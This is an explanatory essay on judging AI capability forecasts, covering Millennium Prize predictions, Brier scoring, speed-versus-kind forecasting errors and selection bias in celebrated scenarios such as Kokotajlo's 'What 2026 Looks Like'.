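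The forecast event happened within a year. In September 2026, as Scientific American reported, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. The dispute over who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes doesn't affect the answer, because the question covers help as well as solutions.

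If the judge counts a proof as solving the problem, the median expert's Brier scores are 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. But some panellists had given low probabilities because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. A judge who waits for the award would have to answer "no" for 2027, despite two proofs in 2026. The word "solving" needed to be defined as carefully as Brooks's "driverless".

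The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI at least an even chance of solving one of the problems by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Many of the optimists had noticed that Google DeepMind's chief executive expected his company to solve one within about 18 months. A different company did so in about that time. The pessimists pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of somebody solving another by the end of 2030, with or without AI, was about 20%, the same chance that the median expert gave AI.

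The Metaculus crowd's forecast was also too late. In November 2025, its median date for the next solution of a Millennium Prize problem by anyone was September 2031, according to the related questions listed beside *Next millenium prize problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020). Even the early end of the displayed range, October 2028, was two years after the actual solution.

One event happening after a panel gave it a 10% chance doesn't show that the panel is badly calibrated. But in the tournament, the 2022 survey and the LEAP question, forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do. Although these misses aren't independent, a forecaster should still put more probability on early dates for AI capabilities.

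That advice hardly affects the typing question, where most of the doubt is about employers rather than AI. There is less evidence on adoption. People underestimated AI companies' revenue and the number of chatbot users, but neither figure measures how many people have stopped typing code.

### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

To try to find out whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over six or more, the tournament's researchers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate people were about as worried as the rest. Similarly, in the AI 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

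Both results show only that accurate forecasters disagree about the long run, not that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Nobody will know which forecasters are right until the questions resolve, and the next group in the tournament resolves in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to measure directly whether short-run accuracy carries over to the long run by comparing those eight-year forecasts with the results from 2025.

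Some evidence about longer-range forecasts comes from politics. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about slow-changing political matters up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In a 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked at old forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, because most were too vague to judge, had no probabilities, or had no baseline for comparison.

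### Wrong speed or wrong kind

A forecaster can be wrong about how fast something happens or about what happens. Cotra's model was mostly wrong about speed. Computing power and better algorithms did drive progress, as the model assumed, and replacing a few growth rates brings its forecast in line with current ones. Kokotajlo's prediction of separate internets was wrong about what would happen, and no change to the dates would make it right.

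| Forecast | Wrong speed | Wrong kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | Little overall | Which tasks would be easy |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Algorithmic progress | None clear so far |
| "What 2026 Looks Like", 2021 | Chip controls, chip factories | Political division, training on games |
| LEAP on the Millennium Prize, 2025 | Most forecasts too slow | Some panellists' belief that AI would need a new design |

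Rethink Priorities used a test that can separate errors about the speed of progress from errors about its order. The test multiplies every waiting time in a set of forecasts by the same number and checks whether the score improves. If it improves a lot, the forecaster misjudged the speed. Moving the 2016 survey's dates earlier or later didn't improve its score, so most of the error was in the order of the tasks. The researchers surveyed expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, long before it could answer open-ended questions. By 2023, AI could answer such questions but still hadn't beaten the best Angry Birds players.

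A forecaster who was wrong about the speed of change can keep the same picture of the future and rescale the dates, as the AI Futures Project did when it found progress running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If the forecast described the wrong kind of future, the forecaster has to rethink the causes. Suppose the typing question resolves "no" in January 2032 with the share at 8%. If the share has been falling by three points a year, the forecaster was about a year too early. If it has been stuck at 8% since 2029 because some employers insist on handwritten code, rescaling the dates won't help. Both cases get the same Brier score, and only the yearly surveys show the difference.

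Sometimes nobody can tell yet whether a prediction is wrong or just late. The State of AI Report marked its prediction about chips and the trade war as a miss, but the prediction came true three years later.

### Why famous forecasts mislead

People still discuss Kokotajlo's essay because so much of it came true. He wrote it for a workshop on imagining the future in detail, and a participant whose scenario failed is unlikely to be interviewed about it five years later. Readers who see only the successes will overestimate how reliable five-year scenarios are.

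The effect could be large. Suppose 200 people write five-year scenarios about AI. Ten of them are skilled and have a 40% chance of producing one that looks this accurate, while the other 190 have a 2% chance. About four skilled writers and four lucky ones would succeed. Anyone who read only those eight scenarios would see a perfect record, although about 192 of the 200 had failed.

The success is still good evidence of the forecaster's skill. In the example, it raises a writer's chance of being skilled from 5% to about 50%. Kokotajlo also had knowledge that most people lacked. When a reader, Thane (2025), asked whether he had made unusually good predictions or just paid attention to the right things early, he answered that paying attention to the right things early is the best way to make such predictions. He recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the essay "about right"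 in 2021. If so, his success came partly from a view that many insiders shared. That view is now widely known, so it gives a forecaster less of an advantage than it did then.

Kokotajlo chose his examples of good forecasters after the fact. He told Collier that "sensible moderates" have done badly on AI for a decade, and named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as one of the people who were most right, because in the 2000s Legg was predicting AGI for the late 2020s. But that prediction hasn't come due. Kokotajlo also said that a small minority, including Dario Amodei, had expected AGI by now. A fair comparison would need a list of bold and moderate forecasters drawn up before the results were known.

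The surveys and the tournament come closer to this, because the organisers chose the participants in advance and reported the failures along with the successes. Some selection remains, since organisers choose the questions and only some people reply. About one in five of the researchers Grace contacted in 2016 answered. Anyone who runs a scenario workshop could also guard against selective reporting by publishing all the scenarios together on the day of the workshop and naming a grader for the whole set.
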